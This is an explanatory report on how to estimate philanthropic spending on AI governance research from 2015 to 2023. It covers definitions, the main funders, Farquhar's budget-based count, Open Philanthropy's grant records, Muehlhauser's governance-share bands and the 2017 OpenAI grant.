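# Estimating philanthropic spending on AI governance research, 2015 to 2023

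## What counts as philanthropic spending on AI governance research

Philanthropic spending on AI governance research is the money that private donors and foundations give to people who study how laws, standards, company policies and institutions can shape artificial intelligence. Between 2015 and 2023, much of it came from a small group of funders worried about extreme risks from AI. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes how this group put technical research first and turned a large part of its attention to policy only after ChatGPT had made AI a public issue in late 2022. Other foundations funded work on bias, surveillance and accountability, some of which also concerns governance.

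No statistical office publishes a total for philanthropic spending on AI governance research. Anyone estimating it first has to decide what counts as AI governance, how much of that is research, whose money is philanthropic, and when a dollar counts as spent.

### Governance, and the part of it that is research

Luke Muehlhauser gave a workable definition of AI governance in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in 2020 for the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder of the period. He defined it as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will influence how the development and use of AI affect society. He added that the institutions are "not just governments", so the definition includes standards bodies and a company's internal rule on when to release a model.

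Muehlhauser then divided the work into governance research, which improves the collective understanding of how to govern AI well, and governance practice and influence, which raises the odds that companies, governments and others put good ideas into effect. Many writers use one name for both. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for instance, uses "AI governance" to mean the study or practice of governing AI, which covers the work of both political scientists and lobbyists. A grant total labeled "AI governance" will usually include both kinds of work.

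A definition from official statistics can help separate research from other work. *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015), a chapter of the OECD manual for measuring research spending, defines research and development as creative and systematic work that adds to the stock of knowledge, expressly including knowledge of culture and society. Work in law and political science can therefore qualify, but a memo that explains known findings to a minister does not. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) clearly qualifies because it describes the existing international arrangements as a set of partly overlapping bodies without a centre and examines what democracy and justice would require of them.

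Open Philanthropy's own governance grants covered much more than this. Besides research, Muehlhauser names advocacy, scholarships, career advice, and training and advice for governments and companies. He published a list of every grant that Open Philanthropy made at least partly in the hope of affecting AI governance. Because the list is based on the funder's motives, a recipient may have produced no research at all. Open Philanthropy was concerned with "transformative AI", meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it chose governance work that might improve the outcome of such a change, whether or not the recipient shared that concern.

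### The borders with technical safety and ethics

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems themselves reliable and aligned with what people intend. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for such research includes adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs that make a model fail, and sophisticated misbehaviour in language models among its listed areas. AI ethics deals with harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance, and automated refusals that nobody takes responsibility for. Foundations often classify AI ethics work as "technology and society" or "digital rights".

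AI safety and AI ethics seem easier to separate by paper than by researcher. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their vocabulary. It found 2,874 with only safety terms, 2,959 with only ethics terms and 609 with both. Of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of the papers, about half (2,328) had used both vocabularies. Some of this overlap comes from the method, since a single stray keyword is enough to count a researcher as "mixed". But grants go to people and institutes more often than to single papers, so the count of researchers is probably the better guide to how hard grants will be to classify.

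Roytburg and Miller also have no separate category for governance, so their governance papers must be classed as safety or ethics, or excluded. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which maps 3,555 papers from the two fields, suggests that this matters because weak governance mechanisms are among the concerns that safety and ethics researchers share. An estimate of governance funding therefore has to include grants from both fields, and some kinds of recipient make that hard.

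Some grants go to think tanks that both do research and advise policymakers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, for example, publishes research on AI and national security and also briefs officials. Muehlhauser cites the grants to CSET and to the Wilson Center in Washington as examples of training and advice. All of such a grant goes to AI governance, but only part of it pays for governance research, and the grant record (the entry with recipient, amount, date and purpose) seldom shows how much. Open Philanthropy's list has no column for it. A sensible estimate is a range from the amount spent on identifiable studies to the full grant.

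A grant to an institute with technical and policy teams may only partly fund governance research. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, founded to study threats to humanity's survival, also housed a governance group, GovAI, for some years. In 2020 Open Philanthropy made one grant to the institute for GovAI and another that renewed its broader support. The GovAI grant counts entirely as governance spending, but the renewal supported work on several catastrophic risks, so dividing it requires a governance share, the fraction of a grant that supports AI governance. Muehlhauser published rough shares for his grants and called them guesses.

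Technical teams sometimes do governance work. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) invited projects in "technical AI governance" in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. Its examples included model evaluations, security standards for AI developers and the governance of computing power. A fair way to classify such projects is by the purpose of their results. A training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its users belongs to technical safety, while a test that a regulator could use to decide whether a company may release the model belongs to governance. Some evaluations serve both purposes, so their classification will remain somewhat arbitrary. Few funders used the heading "technical AI governance" for most of the years to 2023, so older records of this work may well be filed under technical safety.

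Finally, suppose that researchers audit a bank's lending model and find that it turns down too many applicants from one part of town. The audit is AI ethics research because it documents a present harm in a particular system. If the same people then study whether a law requiring yearly audits would change how banks behave, they are doing governance research by Muehlhauser's definition. A funder with Open Philanthropy's priorities would probably not fund that study, since Coefficient Giving's call excludes governance work without major relevance to global catastrophic risk. The grant is more likely to appear in the records of a foundation concerned with digital rights. An estimate should classify projects by what they study, regardless of who funds them, and one that draws only on safety funders will miss this kind of research.

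### Whose money is philanthropic

Money is philanthropic when a private person or organization gives it for a public purpose and gets no product, service or ownership stake in return. For example, according to Campos and Schiff, the technology investor Peter Thiel was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety charity, and also the first investor in the AI company DeepMind. Only his donations count as philanthropy, even if the same interest in AI motivated his investment.

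Research statisticians classify funding by the sector it comes from. The OECD's *Institutional sectors and classifications for R&D statistics* (2015) lists five sectors: business, higher education, government, private non-profit organisations, and the rest of the world. According to the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the private non-profit sector is a residual category that includes households and individuals as well as charities. It is the official category closest to philanthropy, but a poor substitute, because a charity may depend on government contracts and a foreign foundation's grant is counted under the rest of the world.

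The useful principle is to classify spending by the original source of the money. An AI company pays for its own safety and policy teams, so their cost is business spending, even when the work is public-spirited. A company's gift to an independent charity counts as philanthropy if the charity owes the company nothing in return. A government grant remains government money even when a charity receives it or passes it on. The recipient's legal form matters little. Open Philanthropy's governance list includes WestExec, a consulting firm, and OpenAI in 2017, when it was still a non-profit.

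University money needs more care because one professor's salary can come from several sources. Eurostat's *Public general university funds* (2022), a guide from the European Union's statistical office, credits earmarked grants to whoever gave them and treats income from endowments and student fees as the university's own funds. It notes a dispute over how to classify the general grant that a ministry pays towards teaching and research, since the state supplies the money but the university decides how to use it. In international comparisons, Eurostat assigns this grant to government. Applied to AI governance, these rules include a foundation's grant for a research post but exclude the hours that a law professor on an ordinary salary spends on AI regulation. A donor's new gift to endow a chair would count when the donor makes it, but the income from that endowment in later years would not,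 because that would count the same gift twice.

A philanthropic total is therefore smaller than the full cost of the research. The gap may be wide in universities, where much scholarship on law and politics needs no outside grant.

### The main funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing AI risk at $330 million by 2023, which includes technical safety and much other work outside governance. Good Ventures supplied most of the money while Open Philanthropy chose the grants, so the same grant can appear under either name.

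The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and passed much of it on to researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants that come mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from many givers and makes small grants, often to individuals. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders in 2022 and closed when the exchange collapsed that November. Ford and MacArthur, two large and much older American foundations, fund AI ethics, though AI is only one of many subjects they support.

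### From pledge to expenditure

"Gave" can refer to any of four events, which the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI) data standard distinguishes. A pledge is a non-binding indication of what a donor intends to give. A commitment, or award, is a firm written obligation to provide a stated amount on stated terms. A disbursement, or payment, puts money at the recipient's disposal. An expenditure is money spent on goods and services for the activity, which in a research institute means mostly salaries.

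The amount and date of a grant can differ depending on whether one counts the announcement, the signed agreement, the payments or the recipient's spending. Suppose a foundation announces in November 2018 that it hopes to give an institute about $4 million. In March 2019 it signs an agreement for $3 million, which it pays in three equal instalments. The institute takes longer than planned to hire and spends the last of the money in 2022.

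| Year | Award | Payment | Institute's expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.0m | $1.0m | $0.4m |
| 2020 | – | $1.0m | $0.9m |
| 2021 | – | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| 2022 | – | – | $0.7m |
| Total | $3.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |

The $4 million pledge should never enter a total. The award basis counts the whole $3 million in 2019, whereas the spending basis spreads it over four years. The two totals agree over a long enough period, but a period that ends in 2023 leaves out the later spending from some grants. If the foundation had signed the same grant four years later, in March 2023, the total for 2015 to 2023 would include $3 million on the award basis and only $0.4 million on the spending basis. When a field is growing and many large grants are awarded near the end of the period, the award basis will greatly overstate the work researchers have done.

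American tax filings also complicate the count. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2025), the charitable expenditures in a foundation's books need not match those in another column of the same form unless the foundation keeps its books on a cash basis. The tax software company Intuit explains how to mark a grant on the form as approved for future payment. The invented foundation could therefore list $1 million as paid in 2019 and $2 million as approved for future payment, then list the $2 million again as it paid the instalments.

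### Four routes to an estimate

A researcher can start from what each recipient governance group spends in a year. This method includes money from donors who publish nothing, and it comes closest to the spending basis. However, government grants and fees may fund some of that spending, and the method misses any group the researcher doesn't know about.

Another approach starts from funders' published lists. These usually record awards, often with a page on the purpose of each grant, which makes classification easier. This approach misses private donors who keep no public list.

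Tax filings can be used to find grants from foundations that don't publish their own grant lists. US private foundations itemise their grants on Form 990-PF, as NCFP's *What is the 990-PF and who needs to fill one out?* explains, while public charities file Form 990. Candid, a US non-profit, compiles and classifies grants from these filings and other sources. The forms describe each grant's purpose only briefly, and a foundation's filing doesn't include gifts that an individual makes directly to a charity.

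The last of the four routes is a compiled database, in which researchers or volunteers merge several of these sources. It can have the widest coverage, but it can also mix one funder's awards with another's payments and a third's annual budget, so anyone adding up the figures needs to check what each one measures.

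## Counting from the budgets of research groups, 2014 to 2017

Adding up the budgets of research groups works best in a small field whose members know one another. AI safety was such a field in 2014, when the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California did almost all of the work and together spent $1.75 million. This information comes from a count by Seb Farquhar, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which was published in February 2017 by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the use of evidence in deciding how to do good.

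Open Philanthropy's earlier survey of the field, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed five organisations, with a budget or revenue figure for only two. Farquhar filled such gaps by asking people and, where that failed, by guessing. He published the underlying spreadsheet, so readers can see which numbers are guesses.

### How Farquhar counted

Farquhar included a project if it described itself as AI safety work or if people in the field told him it was. He excluded mainstream computer science research on verifying that software behaves correctly, even where it might turn out to matter for safety. He also excluded people working on near-term AI policy, which is a serious omission for anyone estimating governance spending.

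Some organisations worked on AI safety only part of the time. For these, Farquhar estimated what proportion of their projects concerned AI safety and counted that share of the budget. The spreadsheet lists only the resulting amounts, so readers can't check the individual proportions.

Farquhar then tried to enter money in the year the work happened, whatever the date of the grant. This is close to the spending basis and can differ a good deal from income. For 2014, he entered a budget of $0.95 million for MIRI, which raised $1,237,557 that year, according to Open Philanthropy.

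Companies don't publish what their safety teams cost. Farquhar talked to some of their researchers and to people outside the companies, estimated how many researchers worked on safety, and assumed each cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. The results are very rough, as he admitted. He entered $1.0 million for Google DeepMind in 2016, which would pay for 3.3 researchers for a full year (own arithmetic, 1.0 ÷ 0.3). He estimated that the team had three or four people at the end of 2016 and noted that most of them had only just joined. The figure therefore looks more like the annual cost of the year-end team than what DeepMind spent in 2016.

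The count came to $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. Farquhar called the forecast "a very loose guess". It includes $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation whose plans he didn't know. Even with that sum, the rows for 2017 add up to only about $10.1 million.

None of these totals covers only philanthropy. Company teams account for $0.70 million in 2015 and $1.60 million in 2016, leaving $2.58 million and $4.96 million for everyone else (own arithmetic). This division is imperfect because Farquhar classified OpenAI as industry when it was still a non-profit.

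### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

Of the 45 rows in the spreadsheet, 34 are grants from a single Future of Life Institute programme. Elon Musk announced his $10 million donation after the institute's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and the institute then invited proposals. According to Open Philanthropy, it initially planned to give out $6 million of Musk's money. Around 300 researchers and groups requested a total of $105 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, and the institute announced 37 winners on 1 July 2015.

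Published totals for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grants range from $6.5 million to $7.1 million. The press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives about $7 million. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, but the individual amounts it lists add up to $6.70 million (own arithmetic). The institute's current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The listed amounts were recommendations, so some of the difference may come from changes before payment.

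The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for research on AI strategy. The other projects were small, and many ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. The institute paid for these through consecutive one-year grants.

To estimate when this money was spent, Farquhar assumed that recipients spent none of it in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. He wrote that the percentages came from aggregate data and that he had shifted the spending slightly later because universities take months to process a grant.

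The percentages closely match the institute's payments, moved one year later. In 2015 the institute spent $2.9 million, and the 89% that went to these grants equals about 37% of $7 million. In 2016 it spent $2.6 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), and the 84% that went to AI research equals about 31% of $7 million (own arithmetic in both cases). If the schedule came from these payments, it assumes a delay of a full year.

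A one-year delay is too long for at least some projects. The institute expected most to start by September 2015. AI Impacts, a small project that studies when advanced AI might arrive, announced at the time that it had received $49,310 for work from September 2015 to September 2016. Farquhar's schedule places almost two-thirds of that grant after 2016. He made an exception for the Oxford and Cambridge centre, entering $0.13 million for 2015 and $0.50 million for each of the next two years, which matches steady spending over three years from October 2015.

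### Rebuilding the strategy line

Farquhar had no category for governance. The nearest is "AI Strategy", which has ten rows.

| Row ($m) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, macrostrategy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Oxford and Cambridge strategy centre | – | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harvard, mechanism design for AI architectures | – | – | 0.07 | 0.06 |
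| Michigan, AI threats to the financial system | – | – | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, uncertainty in AI safety | – | – | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | – | – | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Stanford, transition to an AI economy | – | – | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| AI Impacts | – | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Global Politics of AI | – | – | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Cornell, scaling up AI systems | – | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
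| Sum (own arithmetic) | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Farquhar's total for AI safety | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 |
| Strategy as a share of the total (own arithmetic) | 46% | 28% | 23% | 20% |

Strategy's share halved between 2014 and 2016, partly because companies entered the field. Excluding the company teams, the share was 36% in 2015 and 30% in 2016 (our calculation).

Farquhar wrote in the post that strategy budgets grew by "about 20%" in 2016, but the rows show growth of 61%, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million. His 7 February update to one version of the post can't explain the difference, because the Centre's copy of 1 February already has the 20% figure. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the copy of 20 February, has it too.

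Leaving out the strategy centre lowers growth to 25%, and counting only the two largest rows gives 29%. Dating the grants differently comes closer. The seven small grants from the Future of Life Institute in this line total $770,248. If 37% of that sum is counted in 2015 and 31% in 2016, in line with the institute's payments, and the other rows stay the same, the line rises from $1.21 million to $1.46 million, or about 20% (own arithmetic). Farquhar may have written the sentence before he added the delay and then forgotten to change it. The match could also be a coincidence. In either case, strategy grew more slowly than the whole field, which doubled, so his broader point that non-technical funding was falling behind still holds despite the discrepancy, though a closer look at the largest row casts more doubt on it.

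### How much of the line was governance research

The macrostrategy row makes up 86% of the strategy line in 2015 and 47% in 2016, and Farquhar gave its source only as "Conversation". The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists macrostrategy, AI strategy, technical AI safety and biotechnology safety as separate areas. The institute's macrostrategy work included ethics, the assessment of risks to human survival, and the Fermi paradox (why there is no sign of life elsewhere in the universe), little of which is about how to govern AI.

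The macrostrategy row also seems to cover much more than macrostrategy, as Farquhar appears to have put nearly the whole institute under strategy. The institute's revenue and expenses were each around £1 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), or $1.23 million at the exchange rate of the grant described there. The macrostrategy row and the strategy centre together come to $1.20 million in 2016, which would leave very little for the institute's biosecurity staff or its technical work with DeepMind. The comparison is rough because some of the centre's money belonged to Cambridge.

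The institute's review doesn't break down spending by subject, so any correction requires judgement. Counting half of the macrostrategy row is a reasonable first test, but it may be too much, because the institute hired its AI policy researcher, Miles Brundage, for the strategy centre, which has its own row.

The centre, too, worked on more than governance. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* describes a planned team of computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts. The publications that the Future of Life Institute credits to the centre's grant include *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a technical paper on how to stop systems that learn by trial and error from resisting interruption. A second test therefore halves the amounts in both rows.

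| What counts as AI governance (own arithmetic) | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole strategy line | $0.93m (28% of total) | $1.50m (23%) |
| Half of the macrostrategy row, all other rows | $0.53m (16%) | $1.15m (18%) |
| Half of macrostrategy and half of the strategy centre, all other rows | $0.47m (14%) | $0.90m (14%) |

If half of the macrostrategy row is counted as governance, governance spending grew by 117% in 2016, slightly faster than the field as a whole. The conclusion that non-technical work was falling behind therefore depends on how one classifies a single institute.

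The spreadsheet omits three of the Future of Life Institute's 37 grants, all of which concern policy. Peter Asaro of the New School received $116,974 to study who should be liable when autonomous systems cause harm, and Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study human control of autonomous weapons. Both projects fit Muehlhauser's definition of governance research, and on Farquhar's schedule they would add $0.09 million to the 2016 figure. The third grant, $69,000 to Moshe Vardi of Rice University, paid for a one-day meeting on AI and jobs in 2017, which is harder to call research. Farquhar's exclusion of near-term policy probably explains all three omissions, although he kept the Stanford project on the economic transition.

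Farquhar classed two more grants under other headings, putting a series of workshops on responsible innovation under outreach and an Oxford project on a code of ethics for AI researchers under ethics. Together they would add up to $0.11 million in 2016. The Harvard and Cornell projects look technical from their titles, and removing them would subtract $0.08 million. Of the same 37 grants, Open Philanthropy counted six projects related to policy and strategy, whereas Farquhar put eight under strategy and left out Asaro and Roff. With so few grants, one disputed classification can change the result by several per cent.

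These adjustments give a 2016 range of about $0.8 million to $1.7 million (own arithmetic). The low figure includes half of each Oxford row and excludes the Harvard and Cornell projects. The high figure includes the whole strategy line and adds Asaro, Roff, the workshops and the code of ethics. The range omits policy research by people outside the AI safety community and includes some public money, because the European Research Council was one of the Future of Humanity Institute's funders.

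### Where budgets help, and why they became harder to use

Budgets are a good guide to when work took place. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of £1,620,452 to the Future of Humanity Institute, which planned to put £1 million of it into reserves. A count of awards would include the full sum in 2017, while a count of budgets would include the reserves only when the institute drew on them, which might be years later or never. The budget count would also include gifts from the institute's individual donors.

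The method depends on people who know what each group spends, and Farquhar was already short of them in 2016. His figures that year for macrostrategy, the Global Politics of AI group and the three company teams came from conversations, loose estimates or guesses. Those five rows add up to $2.32 million, or 35% of the total (own arithmetic). He wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes by then, but his spreadsheet names only 33. A reader asked for the full list in the comments and received no answer there.

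The budgets of large institutes also became harder to divide by programme. Open Philanthropy later gave the Future of Humanity Institute a package of awards for AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy, and changed the amount five times between November 2018 and January 2021. Part of the money was for the institute's AI governance programme. To use the budget method for those years, a researcher would need internal accounts from the institute and from every university centre and think tank that had taken up the subject since 2017. Published grants at least come with an amount and a date, and later attempts to total the field's funding relied on them much more heavily.

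## Counting from the grant lists that funders publish

Anyone can read a funder's published grant list without asking an institute for its accounts. The most important list for AI governance is Open Philanthropy's. It shows who received money, how much and when, but makes it hard to tell how much went to governance, because Open Philanthropy didn't separate governance grants from its other AI grants.

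### What an Open Philanthropy record contains

Each entry in Open Philanthropy's database lists the grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), formerly the governance group at the Future of Humanity Institute, is the recipient in five entries up to 2023.

| Title of the grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| General Support (2020) | $450,000 |
| AI Field Building | $2,537,600 |
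| Compute Strategy Workshop | $50,532 |
| Research Assistant | $19,200 |
| General Support (2023) | $3,000,000 |
| Sum (own arithmetic) | $6,057,332 |

All five grants have the same focus area, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Open Philanthropy also used that label for its grants to OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and for scholarships to people who wanted careers in AI policy. It named its focus areas after the problems it hoped to reduce, and it funded both technical research and governance to reduce this one. A researcher who filters the database by focus area therefore gets a single total for AI risk and can't use the label to separate governance from technical research.

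The filter may also miss some governance work. On its website, Open Philanthropy listed AI as a separate focus area from forecasting, biosecurity and "capacity building" against global catastrophes. A grant for career advice or forecasting could support AI governance but be listed under one of these other areas.

Recipients' names help identify governance spending when an organisation does little else, as with GovAI, but even then they don't separate research from other work. The field-building grant, which is 42% of the five-grant sum (own arithmetic), presumably went partly to bringing new people into the field, which is governance spending but not necessarily research.

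Lists can also name the recipient of the same grant differently. Muehlhauser's list has a 2020 grant to "FHI at Oxford University, for GovAI", whereas the database has a 2020 grant to GovAI itself. These are probably the same grant, and someone who merged the two lists by recipient would count it twice.

Most entries have a separate page about the grant, but for a small grant the page may add almost nothing to the title. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) explains a $32,000 grant in two sentences, the second of which mentions only work on "strategic questions" about the risks of advanced AI. The page on the OpenAI grant, by contrast, covers the case for the grant, its expected benefits, the questions for a later review, and the personal ties between the two organisations.

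A funder may publish a grant's page some time after awarding the grant. Open Philanthropy dates its first support for AI Impacts to December 2016 but published the page in February 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes the causes of such delays. Communications staff drafted the text, the person who had investigated the grant approved it, and the recipient sometimes reviewed it or asked for a delay until its own announcement was ready. Backlogs added to the wait. A count by year should therefore use the award date, especially for grants made in the last months of a year.

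Funders can change grant amounts after publishing them. Longterm Wiki's copy of the scholarship programme's page, *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support*, includes a note that Open Philanthropy had lowered the amount because it got $700 back in September 2020. Open Philanthropy also planned to add the total once it knew who had accepted. The $700 is trivial, but changes like this mean that two people who download the same list a year apart can get different totals without either having made a mistake.

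### The records since the change of name

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join. Each fund now has its own set of featured grants in place of the one central database, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* states that these databases of featured grants contain the vast majority of the grants each fund has made over its history.

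A researcher looking for AI grants from 2015 to 2023 must now decide which funds to search. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted Coefficient Giving's public AI grants from two funds, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the GCR Opportunities Fund (GCR means global catastrophic risks), but its compiler did not know the total of the non-public grants. The fund names don't separate governance from technical work any better than the old focus area did.

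Copies of the database need checking too. *EA Grants Database* describes a site that gathers several funders' grants by script. After the launch, a reader pointed out that the site showed no Coefficient Giving grants since September, although one fund's page listed newer ones, and the developer fixed the fault. For a period ending in 2023, the greater danger is probably counting grants twice, which could happen if someone combines an old download of the central database with the new lists.

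Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still hosts the summary pages it wrote for most grants from 2012 to mid-2025, which includes all of 2015 to 2023. It groups some similar grants into one entry, so the number of entries is an unreliable count of grants. It also says it may publish contracts, such as those for research that anyone can use, so the list may omit some governance studies that Open Philanthropy paid for.

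In rare cases, Coefficient Giving leaves a grant off its public list because publicity could endanger the recipient or make its work much less effective. It mentions politically and legally sensitive settings in particular. These omissions seem more likely to affect policy work than machine learning work, so the list may understate spending on governance slightly more than spending on technical safety. Readers cannot tell from the list how much money is missing.

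### Muehlhauser's list and its three bands

The best guide to the governance share of these grants is a footnote in Muehlhauser's 2020 list of governance grants for Open Philanthropy. In it, he estimated how much of each of the 37 grants effectively supported governance rather than the recipient's other work, and put each grant in one of three bands: over 90%, 35% to 90%, or under 35%.

| Year | Over 90% | 35% to 90% | Under 35% | All grants |
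|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2016 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2020 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Total (own count) | 22 | 4 | 11 | 37 |

The top band is mostly grants for a named person or a policy institute, such as one to the RAND Corporation for the researcher Andrew Lohn. The bottom band has general grants to organisations with wider aims: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Only four grants fall in the middle band. Two went to AI Impacts, one to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and one to OpenAI.

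Muehlhauser warned that these shares "are just guesses" and played no official part in budgeting. He chose the cutoffs of 35% and 90% for convenience, and wrote that the portion of a mixed grant that supported governance was typically unknown. His bands are still worth using, because he worked for the funder and knew why it had made the grants. But a figure computed from them can't be more precise than the bands themselves.

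He also warned that annual spending in this area fluctuated greatly, depending on how much staff time was available and especially on which opportunities turned up. The number of grants varied too, from seven in 2018 to two in 2019 and 17 in 2020. The drop in 2019 therefore does not show a loss of interest, and averaging the years on either side is not a sound way to estimate a missing year. The number of grants is also a poor measure of spending, since one of the two grants in 2019 funded an entire research centre, CSET.

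Muehlhauser's bands cover all governance work, not just research. At least five of the 22 grants in the top band fall under headings he used for work other than research: three to the Wilson Center, one to CSET and one for scholarships. Without a second fraction for the share spent on research, totals from his bands are best treated as an upper limit on spending on governance research.

### Turning the bands into dollars

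The limits of each band can be turned into a simple formula. Let A be the total value of the grants in the top band, B the value of those in the middle band, and C the value of those in the bottom band. The amount for AI governance is then:

- Low: 0.90 × A + 0.35 × B + 0 × C
- Middle: 0.95 × A + 0.625 × B + 0.175 × C
- High: 1.00 × A + 0.90 × B + 0.35 × C

The low version counts every grant at the bottom of its band, the high version at the top, and the middle version at the midpoint. Here is the formula applied to four of Muehlhauser's grants.

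| Grant | Band | Amount | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2017) | 35% to 90% | $30,000,000 | $10,500,000 | $18,750,000 | $27,000,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute (2017) | Under 35% | $1,995,425 | $0 | $349,199 | $698,399 |
| AI Impacts, renewal (2018) | 35% to 90% | $100,000 | $35,000 | $62,500 | $90,000 |
| AI Impacts (2016) | 35% to 90% | $32,000 | $11,200 | $20,000 | $28,800 |

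The governance amounts are this report's own calculations. The amount for the Future of Humanity Institute is the dollar value of a grant made in pounds, which included £1 million for reserves. It comes from Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017).

Each dollar in the top band leaves 10 cents in doubt, compared with 35 cents in the bottom band and 55 cents in the middle. A large grant therefore adds the most uncertainty to the estimate when it falls in the middle band.

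The midpoints aren't best guesses. A grant to a policy institute for one governance project probably goes entirely to governance, so 95% is probably a little low for many grants in the top band. In the bottom band, 0% is certainly too low, because Muehlhauser listed a grant only if governance was part of the reason for making it. It is hard to judge whether 17.5% is too high or too low for the rest. A general grant to 80,000 Hours, for example, might support governance through a few advisers or through a much larger part of the staff.

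The low and high totals are also pessimistic, because they would occur only if all the guesses erred in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel out. If each true share is equally likely to lie anywhere in its band, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is the width of the band divided by the square root of 12. For 22 top-band grants of $1 million each, the combined standard deviation would be only about $0.14 million, on a total of $22 million. For the OpenAI grant alone it would be about $4.8 million, because a single huge grant has no similar grants whose errors could offset its own (own arithmetic in both cases).

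Muehlhauser's list stops in 2020, so anyone extending it to 2023 has to assign the bands themselves. His earlier choices make this easy for some recipients. He put GovAI's 2020 grant in the top band, and its four later grants in the table above can reasonably go there too. Those four total $5.61 million and add between $5.05 million and $5.61 million to the estimate (own arithmetic). For recipients that were new after 2020, or whose work had changed, the researcher has to read the grant page and guess, with less inside knowledge than Muehlhauser had.

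### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing technical AI research. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work. Even so, Muehlhauser placed the grant in a band that starts at 35% for governance.

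The answer probably lies in what Open Philanthropy wanted from the grant. It expected the main benefits to come from a partnership with OpenAI, not simply from the money. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, intensive analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped that close ties to a leading laboratory would help it shape policy discussions if transformative AI seemed near.

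Classifying a grant by the funder's purpose can therefore justify a large governance share, but following the money through OpenAI's accounts can't easily do so. If OpenAI had spent the grant in the same proportions as its other money in early 2017, more than half would have gone to technical research. That would leave less than $15 million for governance (own arithmetic), well below the high figure of $27 million. The true amount might be far lower, because the remainder also had to cover everything else OpenAI did. A 10% governance share would be $3 million.

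Moving the grant down one band gives a range of $0 to $10.5 million, with a middle of $5.25 million. This lowers the middle estimate by $13.5 million (own arithmetic). The spending view seems better for estimating what philanthropy spent on research, because a seat on a board isn't research. But a researcher who overrides Muehlhauser here should say so and consider whether other grants on his list deserve the same treatment.

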